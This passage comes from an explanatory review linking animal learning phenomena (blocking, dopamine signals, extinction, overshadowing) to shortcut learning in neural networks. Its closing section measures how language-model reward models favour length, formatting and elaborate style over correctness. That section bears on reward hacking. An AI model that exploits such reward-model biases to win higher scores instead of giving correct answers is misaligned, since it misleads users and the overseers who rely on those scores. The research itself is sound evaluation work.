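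Maes, Krypotos and colleagues reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that other experiments had found blocking with cues from the same sense. The models Soto relies on can explain a complete absence of blocking only by assuming that animals merge the two cues almost entirely, and the models don't specify in advance when this will happen. Two of the three models also predict that animals will respond less when the second cue is added to the first, but responding did not fall significantly in any of the five same-sense experiments that measured this.

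They also calculate that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, so the chance of missing it in all ten was below 0.01%. The real chance is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that blocking is as strong as published experiments suggest. If researchers tended not to publish their failures, the true effect is smaller. If each experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting blocking, all ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

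Both sides accept that blocking exists, but the failures suggest that it is weaker or more dependent on the details of the procedure than textbooks imply. For example, Soto cites a 2016 experiment by Sanderson and colleagues in which a visual cue blocked a sound in mice only after extra training with the visual cue. Maes and colleagues agree that it matters how noticeable the two cues are, but say the best balance between them is not well understood. The failures are weaker evidence against the broader idea that cues compete because, as Soto notes, Rescorla's experiments, relative validity and several other effects also support it.

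Even when blocking occurs, the animal may have learned about the blocked cue. Under Miller and Matzel's 1988 comparator hypothesis, a rat learns that the light goes with the shock but compares this with what it knows about the noise. It shows little fear of the light because the noise is a better predictor. On this view, presenting the noise many times without a shock should make the rat fear the light more. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts no change, because a cue's weight stays the same when the cue is absent.

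In 1999, Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported that fear of the blocked cue recovered after the better predictor was repeatedly presented without shock, but Holland found no recovery. If Miller and Matzel are right that competition between cues only hides false credit, that credit could reappear when the better predictor stops working.

### Dopamine and redundant cues

In 2001, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys during a blocking experiment. The monkeys first learned that juice followed one picture and not another. Each picture then appeared with a new one, and juice followed both pairs. When the team showed the new pictures alone, the neurons responded much more to the one that had appeared with the picture that hadn't predicted juice than to the other. The monkeys also licked more in anticipation of juice when they saw it. The neurons' activity therefore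 matched what the monkeys had learned, not just how often each picture had come before juice.

In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats when an expected reward would normally have taught the rats nothing about an added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa report that this artificial signal was enough to make the rats learn about the cue. This is strong evidence that a burst of dopamine can cause learning about a redundant cue. It is weaker evidence about what dopamine neurons normally signal, because an artificial burst could imitate a prediction error or something else that promotes learning.

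Changing the reward can also prevent blocking. Animals learn about an added cue if the amount of reward changes, and the rule predicts this when the amount increases. But Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing only the reward's sensory qualities can work too. A rat given a different but equally valuable food makes no error in predicting value, so it must also learn from other kinds of surprise.

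### Learning forwards or backwards

In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns how much reward to expect after a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that it instead learns which cues tend to come before a reward, then calculates the forward prediction from this:

$$P(\text{reward after cue}) = P(\text{cue before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

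Suppose a cue appears 100 times and an animal gets ten rewards, all of them after the cue. The connection is perfect looking backwards, because the cue came before every reward, but weak looking forwards, because only 10% of the cues led to a reward. An animal that learns backwards can wait until something important happens and then search its memory for the cause, so it doesn't have to make predictions from every cue it meets. In a model of this kind of learning called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning.

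In one of the 11 tests, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse, as the retrospective model predicts. If dopamine signaled prediction error, the response should have been strongest at first and weakened as the mouse came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that sugar was worth having.

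The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* argues that such tests rule out only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. It cites a virtual-reality experiment in which dopamine briefly rose when a mouse was suddenly moved closer to a reward and fell when the mouse was moved further away. Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern because the expected reward changes abruptly, but the retrospective model does not appear to reproduce it.

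Other results favour the retrospective model. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dopamine responses to a cue appeared after about 25 trials without the reward, but the drop in dopamine when the reward did not arrive appeared only after about 107 trials. In the standard temporal-difference account, the two should develop together.

In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) adapted Rescorla's method by using two rewards. Rats learned that one sound was followed by food pellets half the time and another by sugar water half the time. The team then also gave one of the rewards between trials, without a sound. The rats checked the food port less during the sound paired with that reward, and their dopamine response to it was weaker too.

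A simple temporal-difference model doesn't explain this. Free rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so both sounds should seem like less of an improvement over that time. The rats evidently kept track of which reward each sound predicted. A temporal-difference learner could do this if it predicted each type of reward separately, so the experiment is clearer evidence against a single all-purpose value than against learning forwards.

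### Extra rewards with and without a warning

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish the two theories. Mice smelled odour A on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. They smelled odour B on 20% of trials, and water never followed it. The remaining trials were blank. The team then replaced the blank trials with trials that gave extra water 75% of the time. Some mice got this water without warning, while others smelled a new odour, C, before it. A third group continued the original training.

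| | Original training | Extra water without warning | Extra water after odour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of water after odour A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of water on other trials | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of water deliveries that followed odour A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Licking in response to odour A | Strong | Clearly reduced | Not reduced |
| Dopamine response to odour A | Strong | Clearly reduced | Somewhat reduced |

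The usual measure of contingency falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups with extra water, so it can't explain why only one of them licked less. The share of water deliveries that followed odour A also falls by the same amount in both groups, which is a problem for the retrospective model. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for that model, and none matched the results.

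Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the mouse also learns the value of waiting between trials. When water may arrive at any moment, waiting is already valuable, so odour A improves the mouse's prospects less. When odour C always comes first, the extra water is never immediate, and waiting is worth less. The best version of the model also assumes that the mouse increasingly expects the next trial as time passes. This fits the behaviour of mice that got water without warning, which stopped licking after odour B and gradually started again.

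Rescorla and Wagner's rule leads to a similar answer, because it credits odour C with the extra water and the surroundings gain little. This behaviour is reasonable, since an animal that finds food under a second tree has little reason to stop looking under the first unless it finds food everywhere.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied for the retrospective side in January 2026. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, they suggest that the mice partly treated odours A and C as the same cue because both came before water. Water after odour C would then still count as water after a familiar kind of odour, which would protect the response to A. The mice in the 2025 experiment did learn about odour C quickly, as this explanation implies. But the team added the assumption to the model after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test, such as replacing odour C with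 a light. If the assumption is right, this should remove much of the protection.

Licking may be an imperfect measure of credit. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2025 data and found that mice licked more on trials when odour A produced a larger dopamine response, even after they had finished learning. Bursts of dopamine between trials, when there was no odour, also tended to come just before licking increased. If dopamine directly encourages licking, a mouse may lick less after odour A while predicting water from it just as accurately.

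The dispute is mainly about how animals assign credit, and it remains open because each model explains some results that the other explains poorly without extra assumptions. Both sides accept that a cue loses influence when rewards start to arrive without it, and that the number of cue-reward pairings alone does not explain this.

### Familiar cues

Animals learn more slowly about familiar cues, an effect psychologists call latent inhibition. Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't explain this, because under the rule a tone that has never predicted anything keeps a weight of zero, just like a new tone. Pearce and Hall instead let the learning rate change, so that an animal pays less attention to a cue once what follows it is no longer surprising.

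Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 for a new tone and 0.05 for a light the animal has seen many times. If both then come before food, the tone ends with a weight of 0.8 and the light with 0.2. The light stays weaker however many times the pair appears. This is usually sensible, because a hum that has been in the room for weeks probably didn't cause today's shock. Animals blame illness on new foods before familiar ones for the same reason.

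Latent inhibition makes the mistake worse when an irrelevant cue is new, because the new cue gets most of the credit. For example, children blamed an unfamiliar ice cream for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Latent inhibition also slows learning when something familiar becomes dangerous.

### Why extinguished responses return

An animal that has given a cue too much credit should be able to correct the mistake by encountering the cue without the reward. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, ten such trials at a learning rate of 0.2 reduce the cue's weight from 1 to 0.11, and further trials bring it close to zero. If these trials had erased the credit, the animal would take as long to relearn the connection as it took to learn it the first time.

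Relearning an extinguished response usually takes much less training than learning it the first time. Extinguished responses can also return by themselves after a break, and a few shocks without the cue can bring back fear of the cue. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, mice gradually stopped licking after odour A when water no longer followed it, but soon started again when the water returned. Jeong and colleagues found in 2022 that dopamine neurons kept responding to a cue well after mice stopped licking in response to it.

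Most researchers explain this by saying that extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first instead of erasing it. In one version, the animal concludes that its situation has changed and applies a different set of predictions. When the reward returns, the animal concludes that the old situation has returned too and resumes its old predictions.

The retrospective model offers a simpler explanation. An animal that learns by looking back from rewards can't update its memory of what precedes them when there are none. It still remembers that the cue came before every reward, and it stops responding only because rewards have become rare. It would lose this memory only if it got rewards that the cue did not precede.

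Jeong and colleagues tested this in 2026 with mice that had learned that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time. For one group, the team played the first tone alone, without sugar, until the mice stopped responding to it. For another, the second tone continued to bring sugar during this stage. Neither tone brought sugar in the next stage, and then the team restored the original arrangement.

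Mice from the first group began responding to the first tone again within a few trials. Mice from the second group took about as long as they had originally, and 40% of them never started again. Suppressing the second group's dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived let those mice relearn quickly.

A third group of mice completed extinction of the first tone, then spent several days getting sugar only after the second. They too were slow to relearn the first tone, although it was never played on those days. This makes it less likely that the other mice that got sugar after the second tone had just learned that the first tone meant no sugar. It is also hard to explain why later rewards would matter if, as some theories propose, the animal decides during extinction whether to keep its old memory.

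The team found similar effects with alcohol and shocks, so the result does not depend on sugar. But they note that earlier pigeon experiments using a similar method reached a different result. If the finding holds, presenting a false cue without the reward is a poor way to remove its credit permanently, and presenting the reward without the cue works better. Rescorla did the same with shocks when he gave them to rats without the tone.

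### Cues that never appear apart from the cause

These limits work well against a tone that sounds regardless of the shock, but less reliably against a cue that arrives after a better one. They all require the animal's experience to differ in some way between the false cue and the real cause. Consider again the light that produces food and the tone that always accompanies it. Food follows every tone and never arrives without one, so the tone's contingency is perfect. The light predicts food no better than the tone does, and if both cues were new at first, neither has an advantage from familiarity. Extinction can't start because food always follows the tone.

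If the animal meets the false cue first, blocking makes the error worse. A rat that hears the tone for ten trials before it can see the light gives the tone a weight of 0.89. By the arithmetic of Kamin's experiment, the light then gains only 0.05 over ten more trials, even though it caused the reward all along.

Occasionally separating the cues corrects the error, but slowly. Suppose the tone and light start at 0.5 each, and once in every hundred trials the tone sounds alone and no food arrives. With a learning rate of 0.2, that trial cuts the tone's weight to 0.4, but the two cues together then predict too little food. Over the next few trials each regains 0.05, which leaves the tone at 0.45. Each tone-alone trial therefore removes only a tenth of the tone's remaining weight. Bringing the tone below 0.05 takes 22 of them, or about 2,200 trials in all.

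Avoiding the cue prevents even this correction. Like the bird that flies off at every rustle, a rat that refuses saccharin after one illness never finds out it was wrong, because it never drinks saccharin again.

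## Why do conspicuous or simple cues win over better ones?

When two new cues always appear together, both have the same contingency with the reward, so animals divide the credit largely by salience, or how noticeable each cue is. A loud noise usually gets more credit than a dim light, even if both predict food perfectly, an effect called overshadowing. In *Lecture VIII* of his 1927 lectures on conditioned reflexes, Pavlov reported that a touch usually overshadowed a change in temperature, and a sound usually overshadowed a light, however often he had rewarded the pair.

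*Intraperitoneal 8-OH-DPAT reduces competition from contextual but not discrete conditioning cues* is mainly about a drug, but it also shows that rats learned to fear a light less when a noise accompanied it. One group learned that a light signalled a shock, and another learned that a light and a noise together did. The experimenters then presented the light alone and measured how much it stopped the rats from drinking. After one training session, the groups barely differed. After a second, the rats trained with only the light feared it much more. The presence of the noise during training accounted for about 5% of the variation in fear after the first session and 43% after the second. The drug did not change this result.

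### How salience divides the credit

If $\alpha_i$ is the salience of cue $i$, and the part of the learning rate that depends on the outcome is set to 1, the full version of Rescorla and Wagner's rule becomes

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha_i\Big(r - \sum_{j\ \text{present}} w_j\Big)$$

When the cues always appear together, the prediction error in the bracket is the same for both. A cue with four times the salience therefore gains four times as much on every trial. Learning stops when the weights add up to 1, so if they all started at zero, each ends at

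$$w_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Saliences of 0.4 and 0.1 give final weights of 0.8 and 0.2. On the first trial, the cues gain 0.4 and 0.1. This halves the error, so on the second trial they gain 0.2 and 0.05. After ten trials, the faint cue has a weight of 0.20, but it would have reached 0.65 if it had appeared alone.

The result is different if only the faint cue is fully reliable. Suppose food comes on half of all trials, and the faint cue appears on exactly those trials. The conspicuous cue appears on 90% of the trials with food and 10% of the trials without food. With the same saliences as before, the average weights change as follows.

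| Trials | Faint cue, always right | Conspicuous cue, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The conspicuous cue leads at first, but if it is wrong on 10% of trials, the faint cue overtakes it after about 59 trials and ends up with nearly all the credit. Salience here affects only the speed of learning. If the conspicuous cue is wrong on only 1% of trials, the faint cue takes about 590 trials to catch up, and a learner that stops before then will rely mostly on the worse cue.

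Overshadowing doesn't always follow this rule. The rule implies that two equally salient cues should each get half the credit, but *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) cites evidence that this mutual overshadowing happens with faint cues and not with strong ones. It also cites experiments by James and Wagner that found signs of overshadowing after a single pairing, when no cue has yet gained any credit to compete with. In those experiments, rats reacted less to either cue alone than to both together. That comparison isn't decisive, because the rule also predicts a stronger reaction to two cues than to one. A better test compares the reaction to a cue trained alongside another with the reaction to a cue trained alone.

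Animals may also learn more about an overshadowed cue than their behavior shows. Matzel, Shuster and Miller (1987), in *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound*, gave thirsty rats a tone that ended with a shock, and turned on a light during the second half of the tone. The tone overshadowed the light. But presenting the tone without the shock could restore the rats' fear of the light, as the comparator hypothesis predicts and Rescorla and Wagner's rule does not.

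A conspicuous cue can even displace a faint one that an animal has already learned to use. *Loss of Control by a Less Valid or by a Less Salient Stimulus* (Dal Martello, 1977) describes two experiments with pigeons and one with rats. The animals first learned that an outcome always followed a faint cue. Later, the outcome came only when a more salient cue accompanied the faint one, and the faint cue lost much of its control over their behaviour. This is hard for the rule to explain, because the faint cue should have blocked learning about the conspicuous one.

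### Salience that changes with experience

Sosa and Treviño argue that salience itself changes as an animal learns. They describe experiments in which untrained rats reared up towards a light or touched the bulb when it came on. The rats did this less as the light kept appearing with no consequence, and more once it was followed by food. To explain such changes, Sosa and Treviño adopt a model by Esber and Haselgrove, which they write as

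$$\alpha_X = \phi_X + \varepsilon_X - k\,V_{\text{pre}\to X}$$

Here $\phi_X$ is the salience that cue $X$ has without any training, because it is bright or loud or stands out from its background. The acquired part, $\varepsilon_X$, grows as the cue comes to predict things that matter to the animal, including the absence of something it expected. The last term reduces salience when the surroundings already predict the cue, and $k$ sets how much.

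Suppose the faint cue, with a salience of 0.1, has gained another 0.5 by previously signalling something important. Its salience is now 0.6, against 0.4 for the conspicuous cue. If these values stay fixed and neither cue yet predicts the new outcome, the faint cue will get 60% of the credit instead of 20%. An experiment by Blaisdell, Denniston and colleagues (2000) fits this. They paired a faint cue with strong saccharin, which rats like, and later paired it with a shock while another cue was present. These rats feared the faint cue more than other rats did when it had never been paired with saccharin. Something similar seems to happen in people. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* found less overshadowing when a category of cue, such as colour, was relevant to the task.

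Letting salience change during learning doesn't always change the result. If both cues are new and their salience rises in proportion to the credit they gain, starting saliences of 0.4 and 0.1 still lead to weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because learning speeds up by the same proportion for both. The change in salience matters most when one cue is already familiar. The model also predicts that learning about a faint cue should start slowly, speed up and then level off, but Sosa and Treviño say that nobody has established whether faint cues consistently produce this pattern.

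### Shortcuts in neural networks

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described a similar problem in neural networks, shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a simple feature that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely on shape. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues note that a hairless cat might fool such a network because its wrinkled skin looks like an elephant's.

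*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more exactly, as one that provides information about the right answer during training that the core feature lacks, but provides no such information when the network is in use. This definition excludes a feature that only duplicates the core one, like a tone that always accompanies the light, although the best-known experiments used features of this kind.

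In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class always combined a 0 with a car, and those in the other combined a 1 with a truck. A network could classify every image correctly from either half, but the trained networks used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between examples didn't reduce accuracy. When the team shuffled the digits instead, the networks did no better than chance, even though the photographs still showed which class was correct. Larger networks and several standard remedies didn't help.

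Researchers call this preference simplicity bias. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such experiments relied on partly artificial pictures because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. A digit is clearly simpler than a truck, but it is much harder to rank the features of an ordinary photograph by simplicity.

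The usual explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Suppose a network starts by giving each class a probability of 50%, so its error is 0.5. The digits are easy to learn, and the network soon gives the right class a probability of 98%, which reduces the error to 0.02. Since this error multiplies every update, the network now learns about the photographs 25 times more slowly than it would have at the start. Learning the digits has removed most of the error it needed to learn the photographs, much as learning a conspicuous cue does in Rescorla and Wagner's rule.

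Pezeshki and colleagues showed in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) that a small change in the data can lead a network to rely on a simpler cue. They trained a network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. Moving the points slightly made a straight line possible, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor a different training algorithm changed this.

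### What recent work confirms and revises

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can dominate what a small nonlinear network learns. Every example is a row of numbers, each 1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and neither number alone helps predict it. The shortcut is the third number, which equals the answer in most examples.

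The network first learns to copy the third number, and does so exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, it ends up almost always right where the shortcut works and almost always wrong where it fails. This happens even with about enough data to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the rows get longer. But in one simulation with rows of 100 numbers and exceptions in 10% of examples, the shortcut still largely kept the network from learning the real rule.

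In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the real rule but also kept the shortcut, with some units specialising in each. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for a single idealised unit, in which the real feature always eventually overtakes the shortcut. If the real feature starts with a strength of 0.01, reducing exceptions from 10% to 1% makes this take nearly five times as long. In the example with the faint cue, rarer mistakes by the conspicuous cue also delayed the correction.

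Starvation also appears with more realistic pictures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual changes across an image), even though the many components carrying fine detail predicted the labels better.

The claim that networks learn nothing about the more complex feature now looks too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digits and photographs and found that the networks' top-ranked components do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore contain information that has no visible effect on its answers, just as a rat can learn more about an overshadowed light than its behaviour suggests. The original finding about the networks' answers still stands.

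A shortcut is spread across a network's layers. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), early layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the core one. The balance depends on the data and the type of network, so repairing one layer may work in one case but not in another.

### Availability against predictivity

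Simplicity is only one reason a feature might be easy for a network to use. Hermann and colleagues call this ease of use "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", which is how often the feature indicates the right answer. They varied the two separately in artificial data. Each example had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a potential shortcut that was never more reliable than that. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input.

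When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one, the shortcut. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less reliable than the other feature. In one setting, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input, this bias grew with the number of layers in the network.

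Hermann and colleagues then used pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, in which each shape's colour indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. They also tested pictures of land and water birds, in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time and the background often matched the type of bird. As the background became more reliable in training, the network made more mistakes on pictures where the bird and background disagreed, and the increase was larger than for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped.

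Linear networks showed little of this bias, as expected from Rescorla and Wagner's rule, which is also linear. The two features in the artificial data sometimes disagreed, and in that case salience affects only how fast a linear learner reaches its final weights. If two inputs never disagree, even a linear network gives more credit to the larger one. An input twice as large as the other contributes four times as much, because its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of weight counts twice as much. Redundant inputs of sizes 2 and 1 would therefore contribute 0.8 and 0.2, the same as cues with saliences of 0.4 and 0.1.

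For networks with one nonlinear layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a trade-off between how often a feature is right and how strong it is in the input. By their formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time can have more influence than one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The formula depends on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of influence. It is therefore more reliable for predicting which feature has more influence than for predicting how much more.

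Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured availability in existing photograph collections. They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. The kernel determines which ways of labelling the examples are quick to learn, and a feature is highly available if labelling the examples by that feature comes close to one of those ways. In the bird pictures and in photographs of celebrities, the shortcut was less predictive than the correct label but more available.

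Lim and colleagues also revised an earlier explanation, that shortcuts arise because networks tend to push the two classes as far apart as possible. They showed that in linear networks the preference for a shortcut can remain even under a strong penalty on large outputs. The tendency may still contribute, but it can't be the only cause.

### Simple and salient are different things

How salient a cue is to an animal depends partly on the animal's senses and where it directs them. A rat can miss a light behind it, whereas a network receives every pixel of an image. Researchers have measured simplicity in networks in several ways. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) mentions measures of how close the boundary between classes is to a straight line and of whether the network uses only a few dimensions of the input, and proposes a measure based on frequency.

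A cue can be simple without being salient, such as a barely audible tone that always comes before food. Salient cues can also predict food in a way that isn't simple. Suppose food comes when either a loud noise or a bright light is on, but not when both are. However loud or bright the cues are, no pair of weights in Rescorla and Wagner's rule gives the right prediction, because a weight of 1 for each cue predicts double the food when they appear together, instead of none.

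Availability includes some of both salience and simplicity. A larger circle is no simpler than a small one, but it takes up more of the picture, so its effect on a network is more like that of salience. Availability can also change with experience. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on varied data first makes complex features easier to learn, which is somewhat like acquired salience.

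### Predicting which cue will win

When a noise and a light are presented together, making the noise louder should earn it more credit. But loudness and brightness have no common physical scale, so it is harder to say in advance how loud a noise must be to match a particular light. The experimenter has to measure how strongly animals react to each cue, or how quickly they learn about each when it is presented alone. Sosa and Treviño think the cleanest measure would be learning from a single pairing, before the cue acquires extra salience, but they admit that one data point is weak evidence. A cue's history can also change a ranking based on intensity alone.

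Lim and colleagues' measure is less predictive than it may appear. They identified the shortcuts by inspecting the answers of networks that had already learned them, then found that these shortcuts were highly available. They also note that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. How fast a feature is learned can also differ from how much it finally influences the network. In their analysis, making a group of examples more extreme speeds up learning of the feature that marks that group, but can reduce the feature's final influence.

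The best evidence for prediction comes from Marty and colleagues, who treat learning as data compression. A rule has a one-off cost, the number of bits needed to describe it, plus a cost for each example it doesn't predict perfectly. With $N$ examples, the total is

$$\text{total bits} = L + N h$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $h$ is the average number of bits needed to give each label once the rule is known. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while the real rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and the real rule is cheaper after that.

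To test this, they used pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour usually matched the answer too. In some versions, a watermark at the edge of the picture gave further clues. They estimated the length of the rule for each feature by training a network on data where only that feature was useful and measuring how quickly it learned. They then predicted how many examples a network trained on the full pictures would need before it switched from one feature to another. Across versions of the task, the correlation between the predicted and actual switching points was 0.976.

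With few examples, the networks used colour, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. But in versions where the watermark was more reliable than the shape, enough data led the networks to memorise the watermarks and rely less on the shape. This shift came later when there were more watermark patterns to memorise.

This counts as advance prediction because the measurements came from separate networks. But Marty and colleagues designed the data themselves and knew all the candidate features. They also assumed that a network relies on one feature at a time, although their networks mixed features around the switching points. The method can predict when a network will use a shortcut only if someone already suspects that shortcut.

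## Which surface features do language-model reward models reward?

Researchers have long suspected that reward models favour long answers. They test for this and similar biases by correlating scores with a feature, by changing the feature in an otherwise identical answer, or by adding the feature to a worse answer to see whether it then outscores the better one. These tests can give conflicting results for the same reward model.

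### Scores that rise with length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs: human ratings of answers to general questions, votes on a technical forum, and artificial dialogues. The correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Length could therefore account for about 52%, 30% and 45% of the variation in scores (the squares of the correlations).

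The imbalance in the training data was much milder. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one 56 to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. The reward model trained on human ratings was right about only 61.5% of its test pairs, so it may have been hardly more accurate than a rule of always picking the longer answer.

Any feature that a program can count can be correlated with reward scores. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters and paragraph breaks. But a correlation with length can't show that length itself earns the higher score, because longer answers often contain more information. To separate length from quality, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the answer's quality plus a bonus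 that depends only on length, and assume that true quality is unrelated to length. They then estimate the bonus from the average score at each length. If longer answers really are better on average, this method counts some of their quality as bias.

The measured correlation between length and score also depends on whether researchers pool answers to different prompts or compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives every essay a score of 5 and every answer to a trivia question a score of 1. Essays are longer, so scores rise with length overall, yet the model never favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues had five reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.32 when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt figure matters more for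 choosing between answers, since the competing answers always share a prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the related point that a reward model's measured reliance on length can change with the set of answers used to measure it.

### Changing one feature

A counterfactual pair is two answers that differ in only one feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 of these pairs for each format they tested, such as bold type, by removing the format from chatbot answers that contained it. They gave the pairs to seven evaluators, including reward models and GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. An evaluator that ignored the format would prefer the formatted version 50% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

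With 200 pairs, chance alone could move this figure by about seven points, so the table lists an evaluator as favouring or disfavouring a format only if its result was further than that from 50%.

| Format | Range of win rates | Evaluators in favour | Evaluators against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 38–99% | 6 | 1 |
| Links | 27–87% | 6 | 1 |
| Lists | 50–94% | 5 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | 29–81% | 4 | 3 |
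| Emoji | 15–97% | 3 | 3 |
| Affirmative tone | 21–89% | 3 | 3 |

Most of the evaluators liked bold type, links and lists, but they disagreed sharply about emoji and tone. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six formats.

These pairs give better evidence than a correlation does that the format itself changes the score. But if two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for format decides every comparison, so a win rate near 100% doesn't mean that the bonus is large. To find out how much a feature matters, researchers have to set it against something else, such as correctness.

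*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which extra wording changed a reward model's score more than a factual error did. The model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19.

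### Style against substance

RM-Bench tests this with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. In Easy pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In Normal pairs, the styles match, and in Hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

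The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy gives a rough idea of how much style matters compared with correctness. Suppose that the two simply add up, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Correctness and style then work together in Easy pairs and against each other in Hard pairs. If $p_E$ and $p_H$ are the accuracies on the two, the weights are

$$w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} + \ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right), \qquad w_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} - \ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)$$

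The table applies this to accuracies from Liu and colleagues, from Wang, Donoway and Murfet, and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a newer family of reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight of correctness | Weight of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.6 | −0.3 |
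| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on open data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The 2024 Skywork model gave slightly more weight to an elaborate style than to correctness, so its accuracy on Hard pairs was below 50%. Its Hard accuracy was lowest on maths (28%) and code (31%). The larger 2025 model did far better, mainly because it was much better at recognising right answers. Its weight on style was only slightly lower, at 0.8 compared with 1.1. An experimental version trained on more data reached 93.5% on Hard pairs.

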